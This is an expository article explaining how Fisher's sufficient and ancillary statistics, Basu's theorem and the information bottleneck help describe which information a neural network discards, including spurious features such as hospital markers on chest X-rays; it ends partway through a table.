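# Using sufficient and ancillary statistics to describe what a neural network ignores

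## Sufficient statistics, ancillary statistics and three meanings of "ignore"

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data carry about an unknown quantity. An ancillary statistic is a summary whose probability distribution is the same whatever the value of that quantity. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced both ideas in the 1920s.

A neural network also summarises data. An image classifier takes in many thousands of pixel values and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The output is a label or a probability for each label. Most of the differences between images are lost along the way. Some should be, such as differences in lighting, which have no bearing on which animal is in a photograph. But training can also leave a network dependent on a spurious feature, one its makers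 never meant it to use. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays may come to rely on the marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its films, because that hospital sees sicker patients. Anyone who audits the network wants to know which information it discards and whether the marker is part of it, and sufficiency and ancillarity offer precise terms for these questions.

### Families and sufficient statistics

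A statistic is any function of the data. Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, use the word in this unrestricted sense, so a statistic need not summarize the data. The mean of a sample is a statistic, and so are its first entry and the whole sample. A network's output is a statistic of its input, and so are the activations (the numbers computed) at any layer.

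Whether a statistic keeps information about an unknown quantity depends on how the data would behave under each possible value of that quantity. Statisticians describe this with a family, which is a set of probability distributions, one for each value of an index usually written θ. For example, if two numbers x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently from N(θ,1), the normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, the family contains one distribution over pairs of numbers for each real θ. The problem is to learn θ from one pair.

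A statistic T is sufficient for a family if, given the value of T, the conditional distribution of the data is the same for every θ. Whatever T leaves out then has no further bearing on θ. The usual check is the factorization criterion, which Neyman gave in 1935 and Halmos and Savage generalised in 1949. The statistic T = t(X) is sufficient if and only if the probability density of the data splits into two factors:

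p(x; θ) = g(t(x); θ) · h(x)

The factor g can depend on θ, but it depends on the data only through t(x). The factor h does not depend on θ. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (Fritz, 2019) writes out the case of data with finitely many possible values, where the reason for this factorization is easy to see. The probability of a data point x equals the probability of the group of points that share its value of T, multiplied by x's share of that probability. The group's probability may depend on θ, but sufficiency means that x's share does not.

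For the two normal draws, write m for their mean and d for the difference x₁ − x₂. Since (x₁ − θ)² + (x₂ − θ)² = 2(m − θ)² + d²/2, the joint density is

p(x; θ) = exp(−(m − θ)²) · exp(−d²/4) / 2π

θ appears only beside m, so the mean is sufficient. Now compare the samples (1,3) and (0,4), which both have mean 2. The density of (1,3) is higher by a factor of e³, about 20, because its two draws lie closer together. But that factor is the same whether θ is 2 or −50, so it cannot help anyone tell one value of θ from another. A network that outputs the mean answers 2 in both cases and loses nothing about θ.

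Someone who has only m can draw a new d from N(0,2) and form the pair m + d/2, m − d/2. This pair will differ from the original but has the same distribution under every θ. Halmos and Savage used this kind of reconstruction to justify working with sufficient statistics for any problem of inference.

All of this depends on the assumed family of distributions. If the variance is also unknown, the spread of the draws is evidence about it, so the mean alone is no longer sufficient. Lehmann and Scheffe give the mean and the sum of squared deviations from it as the sufficient summary for samples of two or more. A network that merges (1,3) with (0,4) then discards evidence about the variance, even though neither the network nor the inputs have changed. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) makes the same point for prediction, where sufficiency also assumes a model, and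 choosing a suitable family for a real task takes judgement.

The complete sample is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't show that a statistic has discarded anything. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) gives an example. Researchers had trained a network to estimate a quantity from two sensory cues, frozen it, and attached its hidden layer to another network that received a third cue. The combined network weighed the three cues optimally, which suggests that the hidden layer represented how uncertain the original estimate was, but a layer that simply copied its inputs did equally well.

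The remedy is to require a minimal sufficient statistic, which is one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as giving the coarsest sufficient partition of the inputs. Lehmann and Scheffe also show how to find one by grouping two data points together whenever the ratio of their densities does not depend on θ. For two normal samples with means m and m′, the ratio contains the term exp(2θ(m − m′)), which is free of θ only if m = m′. The mean is therefore minimal sufficient, and any network that merges samples with different means loses information about θ.

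### Sufficiency for a label

In supervised learning the unknown quantity is usually a label Y, and the definition takes a predictive form. *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks* (2025) calls T sufficient for Y if

P(Y | T(X)) = P(Y | X)

so that someone who knows T(X) predicts the label as well as someone who has the full input. Equivalently, X and Y are independent given T(X). That condition is symmetric, which ties the predictive definition to the older one: given T, the label tells nothing more about the input, and the input tells nothing more about the label. The same condition has a form in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. T is sufficient when T(X) has as much mutual information with Y as X has. Here too the input itself qualifies trivially, as *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) notes.

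In the running example, the label is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the input is two draws from a normal distribution whose mean is the label and whose variance is 1. If m is the mean of the two draws and d is their difference, the log-odds of label 2 against label 0 are 4m − 4. The inputs (1,3) and (0,4) both have m = 2, so both give label 2 a probability of about 98%. A classifier that computes m can therefore discard d.

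*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) defines a condition that is weaker than sufficiency but often enough for a classifier. The condition depends on the loss, the penalty attached to each answer. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if at least one rule that uses only the representation is optimal for that loss. If the loss just counts mistakes, the network needs to pass on only whether the mean m exceeds 1. It can treat an input with mean 1.1 like one with mean 2 and still be optimal, but this discards information about the label, because the probability of label 2 is 60% for the first input and 98% for the second. A loss that scores the stated probabilities would penalise treating the two inputs alike.

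### Ancillary statistics and Basu's theorem

In the normal example, θ cancels in the subtraction, so the difference d follows N(0,2) for every θ. This makes d ancillary, meaning that its distribution does not depend on θ. Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity* (1992), describe ancillarity as in a certain sense the dual of sufficiency. A statistic is sufficient when the conditional distribution of the data given that statistic does not depend on θ.

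The duality is imperfect because a minimal sufficient statistic is essentially unique, but there is usually no single largest ancillary statistic that contains everything irrelevant. For example, if two coins each land heads half the time and match with probability θ, either coin alone is ancillary, but the pair is informative about θ. *Maximal Ancillarity, Semiparametric Efficiency, and the Elimination of Nuisances* (Hallin, Werker and Zhou, 2026) gives a more substantial example with multidimensional errors of unknown distribution. The rankings of the errors along any one coordinate are ancillary with respect to that distribution, but the rankings along several coordinates are not jointly ancillary. An auditor who finds that each feature is individually unrelated to the label therefore cannot conclude that the features are jointly unrelated to it.

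A sufficient summary does not always shed ancillary information, but by Basu's theorem it does if it is complete. A statistic T is complete if every function f with E[f(T)] = 0 for all θ has f(T) = 0 with probability 1. The average of the two draws is complete, but the raw pair is not, since x₁ − x₂ has expectation zero for every θ and is almost never zero. Lehmann and Scheffé use the uniqueness of the Laplace transform to prove that the normal family with unknown mean is complete.

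Basu's theorem: if T is sufficient and complete, every ancillary statistic A is independent of T.

The result dates from 1955, and Basu (2011), in *On Statistics Independent of a Complete Sufficient Statistic*, reprints it in a slightly stronger form that asks for completeness only over bounded functions. Lauritzen (2009), in *Ancillarity and Conditional Inference*, gives a proof of a few lines, in which each assumption has one job:

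1. Take any bounded function k(A) and let c be its average. Because A is ancillary, c does not depend on θ.
2. Let f(t) be the average of k(A) − c given T = t. Because T is sufficient, f does not depend on θ either, so it is a genuine function of T.
3. Averaging f(T) over T gives E[k(A)] − c, which is zero for every θ. Because T is complete, f must itself be zero.

The average of k(A) is therefore c whatever the value of T. Since this holds for every bounded k, A and T are independent.

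The mean and the difference of two normal draws are therefore independent. Someone who sees only the averaging network's output learns nothing about how far apart its inputs were. Knowing the distance would not improve the estimate either, because the mean has variance 1/2 around θ whether the draws are 0.1 or 4 apart.

### When a minimal summary keeps ancillary information

This separation no longer holds if the two draws come from a uniform distribution on the interval from θ to θ + 1. The joint density is 1 if both draws fall inside the interval and 0 otherwise, so the data carry information about θ only through their minimum and maximum, which are together sufficient. This pair is also minimal, because the values of θ compatible with the sample run from the maximum minus 1 to the minimum, and samples with different extremes leave different sets of possible values.

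The range R, the maximum minus the minimum, is a function of this minimal summary. It is also ancillary, because shifting θ moves both extremes equally. *Ancillary Statistics, Complete Statistics*, a set of lecture notes from 2020, derives the density of R. For two draws, the density is 2(1 − r) between 0 and 1, so the average range is 1/3 for every θ. The minimal summary is therefore not complete, because R − 1/3 averages zero for every θ but is not always zero. This means Basu's theorem does not apply. Its conclusion also fails, because R is computed from the minimum and maximum and so cannot be independent of them.

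The range R is worth keeping because it shows how precise the estimate of θ is, although by itself it carries no information about where θ is. The possible values of θ fill an interval of length 1 − R, so the interval has length 0.9 if the draws lie 0.1 apart and only 0.1 if they lie 0.9 apart. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) works through the limiting case, in which the draws are exactly 1 apart and θ is known exactly.

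*Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (Almudevar, 2026) shows what a procedure can lose by neglecting an ancillary statistic, in this case the distance between two bubbles. The bubbles rise from random points along a stranded submarine that extends one unit either side of its hatch, and rescuers must find the hatch. If the bubbles surface 1.8 units apart, the hatch must lie within 0.1 of their midpoint. Yet a standard 50% confidence interval, built from the midpoint's overall distribution, extends 0.29 either side however far apart the bubbles are. Another standard 50% interval runs from one bubble to the other, so it gets longer as the hatch's location becomes more certain. Almudevar points out, however, that rescuers with a single attempt would go to the midpoint regardless of how precise the estimate is. Whether a network can ignore the distance therefore depends again on the loss, since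 the distance matters if the network has to report its uncertainty but not if it only has to name one spot.

Lauritzen's example is closer to medical imaging. A coin toss selects one of two instruments, one with error variance 1 and the other with error variance 100. The choice is ancillary because the coin toss doesn't depend on θ. Suppose the precise instrument reads 4 and we want to know whether θ could be 0. If θ is 0, the chance of a reading above 4 is an unremarkable 0.17 averaged over both instruments, but only 0.00003 for the instrument in use. Similarly, even if blurred scans are equally common among sick and healthy patients, a good diagnostic network should make less confident predictions when the scan is blurred.

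How much ancillary information a minimal summary retains varies greatly between families of distributions. Lehmann and Scholz compare samples of n draws from distributions with an unknown centre. For the normal distribution, the minimal summary is one number, the sample mean. For the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, it is the entire sample in sorted order, which discards only the order in which the values were drawn.

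*When sufficiency is insufficient* claims that a minimal and sufficient code is necessarily invariant to all nuisance variation. This is true if "nuisance" means variation that leaves the posterior (the probabilities one assigns to θ after seeing the data) unchanged, but not if it means anything whose distribution is the same for every θ, since the uniform range is a counterexample. Finding label-independent information in a layer is therefore not enough to show waste or a fault.

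### Level sets, and what "ignore" can mean

Any function sorts its inputs into groups that give the same output. Lehmann and Scheffe call these groups contours, and they are also called level sets. The level sets of the averaging network are diagonal lines. One of them, x₁ + x₂ = 4, contains (1,3), (0,4) and (−96,100). Sufficiency gives no reason to distinguish the last pair from the others, because its density differs from theirs only by a factor that does not involve θ. An engineer might still want to distinguish it, because such extreme readings could mean a sensor is broken.

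Sufficiency depends on how a layer groups inputs, not on the values it outputs. A network that outputs twice the mean has the same level sets as one that outputs the mean, so it keeps the same information. A layer is sufficient for a label if all inputs in each level set have the same label probabilities. A sufficient layer is minimal if inputs with the same label probabilities always share a level set (apart from inputs that have probability zero). Later layers that receive only this layer's output can merge its level sets but cannot split them.

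Every network has level sets, even an untrained one, so we learn little from their existence. A tiny change to a network can also alter its level sets while barely affecting its outputs. If we add one millionth of the difference to the averaging network's output, (1,3) and (0,4) no longer share a level set, though their outputs differ by only two millionths. Saying that a network ignores a particular feature is a more specific claim, and people use "ignore" in at least three senses.

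People who say a network ignores a feature may mean that nobody can recover the feature from a given layer. Strictly, this means the layer's activations are statistically independent of the feature, just as the mean of two independent draws from the same normal distribution is independent of their difference. In practice, researchers train a separate predictor, called a probe, to guess the feature from the activations. If one probe fails, a better one might still succeed.

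They may mean that the distribution of the output does not vary with the feature. For example, the histogram of the network's outputs is the same for films with the hospital marker as for films without it. The output is then ancillary for the family of distributions that the marker indexes. This is a claim about populations, and it concerns only the output, so it can hold even if an earlier layer encodes the marker perfectly.

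Or they may mean that the output for an individual case does not change when someone changes the feature and holds the rest fixed. The result then depends on what "the rest" includes. Going from (1,3) to (0,4) changes the difference and holds the mean fixed, and the averaging network still outputs 2. Going from (1,3) to (0,3) also changes the difference but holds x₂ fixed, and the output drops to 1.5. We can state which change we intend when the input is two numbers, but it may be unclear what a photograph would look like without the feature and with everything else the same.

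*Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* makes a related distinction between functional symmetry, a property of the input–output map, and probabilistic symmetry, a property of distributions. In the normal example, with the mean held fixed, all three senses of "ignore" agree. They disagree if a layer passes on both the mean and the difference but the output depends only on the mean, because a probe can then recover the difference exactly from the layer. Strict independence at a layer implies strict independence at the output if everything the output uses passes through that layer. But ignoring a feature in the population sense doesn't generally guarantee ignoring it in the individual sense, or vice versa. The later steps of an audit therefore test the three senses separately, using probes and information estimates on the layers, comparisons of outputs across groups, and inputs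 edited to change one feature at a time.

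## Deciding which information is task content and which is spurious

Whether a network should ignore the hospital marker on an X-ray is a question about the task, separate from whether the network does ignore it. Sufficiency and ancillarity can help answer the task question only after someone has specified a family of distributions, and a different family can reverse the answer.

### The same feature under two families

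Suppose two hospitals each see equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and each prints its own marker on its chest X-rays. At both hospitals, a lung opacity appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones.

If the parameter is the label (sick or healthy), the marker is ancillary because it has the same distribution for both labels, and a diagnostic network can discard it without becoming less accurate. If the parameter is the hospital, the marker is sufficient because it identifies the hospital, and the opacity is ancillary because it appears in half of the films at each hospital. The two features swap roles even though the films are the same. If an auditor reports only that a layer "discards ancillary information", without naming the parameter, the layer could have discarded either the marker or the opacity that indicates disease.

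Statisticians use both kinds of family. When they want conclusions that do not depend on some nuisance, they index the family by that nuisance and keep the ancillary part. Hallin and colleagues want the largest ancillary statistic, since a smaller one discards information about the quantity of interest.

Which information counts as spurious also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019), in *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process*, argue that whether an analyst may ignore a random process, such as the selection of a sample, depends on the model, the type of inference and its goal. In one of their examples, a survey selects whole clusters, each with the same probability, so everyone is equally likely to be in the sample, but the observations are still dependent. An auditor who takes films from a few hospitals can often ignore that grouping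 when estimating a network's accuracy, but not when stating how uncertain the estimate is.

### Shape and colour

The choice of family matters more when the spurious feature predicts the label. Suppose each image has one of two shapes and one of two colours, and the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour 95% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. The task's designers want the network to use shape.

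Each feature shifts the log-odds of label 1 by a fixed amount. Shape 1 is nine times as likely under label 1 as under label 0 (0.9 against 0.1), so shape shifts the log-odds up or down by ln 9, or 2.20. Colour shifts them by ln 19, or 2.94. The shifts add because the features are independent given the label.

| Shape | Colour | Share of training images | Log-odds of label 1 | Probability of label 1 | The same with colour randomised |
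|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% | +5.14 | 99.4% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 7% | −0.75 | 32% | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 7% | +0.75 | 68% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 43% | −5.14 | 0.6% | 10% |

All four log-odds differ, so a minimal sufficient statistic must distinguish all four kinds of image, which requires both colour and shape. Colour also contributes some unique information, which shape cannot supply. When the two features disagree, colour outweighs shape, so the most accurate classifier follows colour and is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for one that follows shape. If the loss only counts mistakes, colour alone is Bayes-sufficient, and a layer could discard shape, which is all of the task content, without reducing training accuracy.

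If the colours are randomised so that each appears half the time under either label, the probability of an image given its label becomes the probability of its shape given the label, multiplied by ½. Shape alone is then sufficient by the factorization criterion, and colour is ancillary. The accuracy of the rule based on colour falls from 95% to 50%, while the rule based on shape stays at 90%.

A network that keeps reporting the probabilities that were correct in training also does badly when colour is randomised. Its average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label) is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50% without looking at the image. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, prove that this can happen across a nuisance-varying family, a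 set of distributions that differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label.

A summary that is sufficient for the label on the training distribution must therefore keep the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, which implies that using a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. In our example, this depends on shape being an imperfect guide to the label. If shape always agreed with the label, shape alone would be sufficient and the minimal summary would omit colour. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) adopts an assumption common in this research, that the intended features determine the training label perfectly and the spurious ones do not. A method that works on a benchmark built on this assumption may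 fail on a task with noisy labels.

Randomising the nuisance is not always enough either, because real inputs can mix it with the label. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the label is a number y, the nuisance is a number z, and the network sees y − z and y + z, each with added noise. Even if z is unrelated to y, the noise on the two inputs differs, so the best predictor weights them unequally and its prediction still depends partly on z. If z later tends to be twice y, then y − z tends to be −y, so an input that used to rise with the label now falls with it. Puli and colleagues therefore look for a representation that makes z irrelevant to the label when the nuisance is randomised. The sum of the two inputs qualifies, because z cancels.

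### Why "the" ignored part may not exist

Even after everyone agrees that the label indexes the family, there may be no single body of information for the network to ignore. The two coins were a simple case, and a small example from Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, shows how far the trouble goes. There are four possible inputs and two labels:

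| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under label a | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability under label b | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Feature A indicates whether the input is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The first pair has probability 1/3 under both labels, so A is ancillary. Feature B indicates whether the input is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Each pair has probability 1/2 under both labels, so B is also ancillary. Both are maximal, meaning that neither can be made finer and stay ancillary. Yet A and B together identify the input exactly. The four inputs all have different likelihood ratios, so the minimal sufficient statistic discards nothing.

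With equally common labels, the best classifier is right 58% of the time. If either A or B is removed, it does no better than chance. Stated confidence also depends on which feature an auditor holds fixed. For input 1, the classifier's guess is label a. When a is the true label, the classifier is correct for half of the inputs that share input 1's value of A, but for only a third of those that share its value of B.

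A feature can also stop being ancillary when the distribution of another feature changes. Suppose {1, 2} becomes as common as {3, 4}, while the probabilities within each pair stay the same. B now takes its first value 50% of the time under label a and 44% under label b, so it carries information about the label. Evans and Frangakis argue that only ancillaries that remain ancillary under every such change are truly uninformative. These ancillaries do have a single largest member, the laminal ancillary, which is a function of every maximal ancillary. They concede that it is often trivial, and in this example it is a constant.

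Some families of distributions have a unique largest statistic that is free of the nuisance. Hallin and colleagues give one for a single normal observation with known covariance, which is the coordinates of interest minus the part that the other coordinates predict. Images and a network's activations are not guaranteed to have such a structure, so it is better for an audit to name a feature and a family than to refer to "the" information a network ignores.

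### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if it is not causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. More often, researchers objected that a correlation would not hold in new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was one a person would not use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

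These objections can conflict with the causal definition and with each other. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the relationship is stable, and someone could sensibly use the brightness to predict the tides. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends. They also find that researchers who ask for correlations that generalise seldom specify which data the correlations should generalise to. No correlation holds in every possible distribution, so without that restriction every correlation would be spurious.

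Purely statistical definitions give odd results for the coloured shapes. *CARMO* (2024), a method for scoring the answers of language models, defines a criterion as spurious if its covariance with the reward is negligible, even if the two were correlated in training. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), which adds colour to images of clothing, calls the colour spurious when it is random and not spurious when it is fully correlated with the label. Either definition, applied to the training data above, would count colour as relevant at 95% agreement and as spurious only after randomisation, when colour would not help a network trained on the new data predict the label.

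The strength of a feature's association with the label doesn't show whether the feature is task content or spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared features of RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, and found that surface visual features had about as much mutual information with the label as the expression features that the task is about. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even when changing the word would not change the label, and that a label can depend on a word it doesn't correlate with. Almost every input feature correlates with the label to some degree, so he concludes that picking out the dangerous correlations takes domain knowledge.

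### Two processes behind one dataset

One could hope that a cleverer statistic, computed from enough data, would supply that knowledge. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show why it cannot. In their example shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, independently given the label, in data pooled from two environments of equal size. Two different processes produce exactly this distribution:

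- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise, in both environments. Colour then copies the label with 80% accuracy in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise, in both environments. Shape then copies the label with 80% accuracy in one environment and 70% in the other.

Lin and colleagues define the intended features as the direct causes of the label, so the intended feature is shape in one process and colour in the other. Both processes produce the same pooled data, so any procedure that uses only those data must return the same answer for both. Lin and colleagues also prove that for any pooled distribution of the kind they study, some other process yields the same distribution with different intended features.

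Lin and colleagues then built both versions with coloured handwritten digits, and made the spurious feature agree with the label only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training reached 80% test accuracy when colour was the intended feature but 15% when shape was. EIIL, a method designed to infer the environments from a biased model, reached 18% when colour was intended and 67% when shape was. It had succeeded on the usual benchmark because its built-in bias happened to favour the feature the designers intended.

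### What tests on one dataset can establish

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, faced the same limit with real data. They trained models to predict human judgements of texts, such as which jokes readers upvote, and needed to know whether the models had learned quality or incidental features such as the time of posting. They define a feature as spurious when its association with the label runs through a path other than the quality they want to measure. Nobody observes quality directly, so no statistic of text, feature and label from a single observational dataset can identify the path. They add that even a complete causal graph would not settle whether a feature is spurious, because the graph lists the paths but does not determine which are illegitimate. That depends on what the label ought to measure, which people have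 to argue for.

The audit gathers evidence for a decision. Each test checks one suspected path, and the audit records the result and the assumption behind it.

Channel tests check which features of a text affect a criterion's scores. One test scrambles the words of every text. If a criterion named "builds to a surprise" still separates popular jokes from unpopular ones, its scores must depend on vocabulary or length, since scrambling has destroyed the build-up. Another trains a simple classifier on short strings of characters, which tend to reveal traces of how the texts were collected, and checks whether the criterion's scores correlate with the classifier's.

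Path tests hold a suspected spurious variable fixed. If a criterion predicts the label across all posts but not among posts from the same period, it predicted the label through its association with the period. Where possible, Spangher and colleagues also change how the data are collected. They had transcripts of television sketches that aired and sketches that the show cut, but different transcribers had produced the two groups. A classifier could tell the groups apart with an AUC of 0.73 (the probability that it ranks a random aired sketch above a random cut one, where 0.5 is chance). After one speech-recognition system transcribed both groups, the AUC was 0.55.

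Finally, a language model uses the evidence to classify the feature as measuring either the work's quality or its capture, selection or context. A second model resolves disagreements.

To check the audit, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They then wrote a criterion that detected the mark but had a legitimate-sounding name, "typographic closure after the punchline". The criterion's AUC was 0.70 overall and fell to 0.50 when they compared only jokes with the same marking. The scramble test missed it because shuffling moved the mark away from the end of the joke. Two genuine criteria kept their predictive power. The statistical tests were much less effective on real features. They flagged only six of 68 criteria already recorded as nuisances, and the rest depended on the language model's judgment.

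The coloured shapes show why deciding what counts as task content requires judgement. Shape predicts the label among images of the same colour, and colour predicts it among images of the same shape. For shape 1, the probability of label 1 is 99.4% with one colour and 32% with the other. Both features pass the path test because neither is a stand-in for the other. The test can detect a stand-in such as the footnote mark, but it cannot show which of two features is spurious when both help predict the label.

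The adjudicator's success with planted marks is also weaker evidence for contested cases, where no one knows the right answer. For instance, the audit classed a commenter's first-hand local exposure as spurious when predicting which public comments on proposed regulations get a response from the agency. Arguably, though, an agency should pay special attention to the people its rule affects. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for such features changes what a model is predicting, and that their correction also removes some real quality, since a longer story can also be a better one. Their procedure has the advantage of recording each decision so that others can dispute it.

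### Diagrams, environments and specifications

A causal diagram can show which information is task content and which is spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws one for film reviews, in which the writer is a common cause of all the words and some words also affect the sentiment. The word "Titanic" correlates with positive reviews only through the writer, whereas "not" changes the sentiment. A human reader needs "not" too, so making a model insensitive to it would damage the model.

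A diagram also determines which form of independence to require, and requiring the wrong one can exclude task content. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, match three causal structures to three conditions. Depending on the structure, the representation should be independent of the environment, the representation should be independent of the environment given the label, or the label should be independent of the environment given the representation. Suppose that, in the two-hospital example, half of the patients are sick at one hospital and a tenth at the other. The opacity, still present in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, is independent of the hospital given the label. But it appears in 50% of films at the first hospital and 18% at the second, and a patient who has it is sick with probability 90% at the first and 50% at the second.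 The opacity is a genuine sign of disease, yet it meets only the second condition. Behnam and Wang show how to learn which condition fits, by favouring the one that a representation can meet while still predicting well. Their guarantee assumes that one of the three structures is correct and that the environments differ in several specific ways.

A second environment can replace some of this causal knowledge. In the example from Lin and colleagues, separating the environments shows whether colour or shape changes in how often it agrees with the label. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features that support the same best predictor in every environment, used that information to reach 66% test accuracy when shape was intended and 85% when colour was. Pooling the data can hide the evidence completely. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) constructs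 features with opposite correlations in different environments. A feature that agrees with the label 70% of the time in one half of the data and 30% in the other is ancillary in the pooled data but informative within each half.

Comparing environments shows which relationships are stable, but a stable relationship may not be the intended one. If both hospitals put a special marker on films of patients too ill to leave their beds, the marker's association with disease will look stable, while the predictive value of the opacity shifts with the share of sick patients. Collecting new data may not remove a spurious correlation either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds tend to appear against water, so new photographs will show the same pattern, but a photographer's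 signature that happens to appear mostly on pictures of waterbirds will lose its association with them once other people take the pictures.

The most direct option is to declare what the network may use. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) uses the rule of thumb that a word's correlation with the label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label, so "enjoyable" passes but "spielberg" does not. For chest X-rays, Puli and colleagues treat everything outside the lungs as the nuisance, which includes a marker in the corner even if nobody has noticed it. One version of their method then reweights the training data to make the nuisance independent of the label. For the coloured shapes, each image whose colour disagrees with its label would count 19 times as much as one whose colour agrees.

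A declaration that only the lungs count as evidence can be wrong, because it would exclude signs of illness elsewhere along with the marker and keep any spurious feature inside the lungs. Using diagrams or environments still requires a declaration, since someone has to decide which paths are legitimate and which changes between environments the network should withstand. For the X-ray network, a usable declaration would name the disease as the label, the lungs as the permitted evidence, the hospitals where the network must work, and whether it must report its uncertainty or only a diagnosis. This would give "sufficient" and "ancillary" a definite meaning for the task, but only tests of the trained network's behaviour can show whether it complies.

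## Whether training discards what the task does not need

If training reliably turned every layer into a minimal sufficient statistic for the label, an auditor could use the training distribution to work out which inputs each layer merges before measuring anything. Every layer would keep both features of the coloured shapes, and for two normal draws whose mean depends on the label, it would keep their average m and drop their difference d. There is a good argument that training pushes a network's output towards a minimal sufficient statistic, but the argument for its hidden layers is much weaker.

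Classifiers are commonly trained to minimise log loss, which is lowest on average when the network outputs the true probability of each label given the input. Such a network gives two inputs the same output exactly when they have the same label probabilities, so its output is a minimal sufficient statistic. For the two normal draws, the ideal output depends only on m, so training towards it removes d from the network's output without any instruction to do so. Real networks only approximate this ideal, because they learn from finite data.

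If the output is sufficient, the hidden layers must be sufficient too, since later layers cannot recover what an earlier one lost. But they need not be minimal. A network whose hidden layer passes on both m and d, but whose final layer uses only m, has the same loss as one whose hidden layer passes on only m.

Some classifiers discard detail late in training. *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks* cites neural collapse, in which a network's representations of inputs from the same class converge on a single point. Collapse can discard more than sufficiency allows. In the example of the coloured shapes, a layer with one point for each predicted class would keep colour, which decides the best guess, but lose shape.

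### Why exact summaries of fixed size are rare

Statisticians often want a summary that stays small as data accumulate. The mean of n draws from N(θ,1) is a single number whether n is 2 or 2 million. Georges Darmois, Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman showed in 1935 and 1936 that this is unusual. It happens in exponential families, whose densities have the form

p(x; θ) = h(x) · exp(θ₁T₁(x) + … + θₖTₖ(x) − A(θ))

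When we multiply the densities of n independent draws, the exponents add, so the part of the product that involves the parameters depends on the data only through k sums, one for each function T. By the factorization criterion, those sums are sufficient for any n. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the sufficient statistics are the sum of the draws and the sum of their squares.

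The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is the converse. If the densities are smooth and the set of possible values is the same for every θ, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as n grows. The statistic must also vary continuously with the data, since otherwise one real number could store a whole sample in its digits. The Cauchy distribution, for example, is not an exponential family. Each draw x adds −log(1 + (x − θ)²) to the log-likelihood, a curve in θ that peaks at x, and no fixed set of sums can record where all the peaks are. The theorem does not apply to the uniform family from θ to θ + 1 because its set of possible values moves with θ.

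The theorem restricts a classifier much less than it restricts someone estimating θ from a large sample. If there are K labels, K − 1 label probabilities form a minimal sufficient statistic for one input, whatever the distribution. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* relaxes the definition because exact minimal sufficient statistics are rare. For a classifier, a better reason is that even the minimal statistic may contain more than a network can learn reliably from limited data.

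### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the relaxation in 2000 and called it the information bottleneck. Write I(X;T) for the mutual information between the input X and a summary T, and I(T;Y) for that between the summary and the label Y. A minimal sufficient statistic has the smallest I(X;T) of all the summaries that keep the full information about the label, as Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, explain. The bottleneck turns this strict requirement into a trade-off. It chooses T, which may be a random function of the input, to minimise

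I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The number β sets the weight given to each bit of information about the label. If β is 1 or less, an empty summary is optimal, because T cannot contain more information about the label than about the input. As β goes to infinity, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. With limited data, a moderate β can work better because it leads to a summary with fewer distinct values, which makes the relevant information easier to estimate.

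The coloured shapes show what the trade-off does to task content. Take an image to consist only of its shape and colour, and compare four possible summaries, with information in bits:

| Summary keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 3 | Objective at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 0.53 | −0.6 | −9.6 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.71 | −1.1 | −13.3 |
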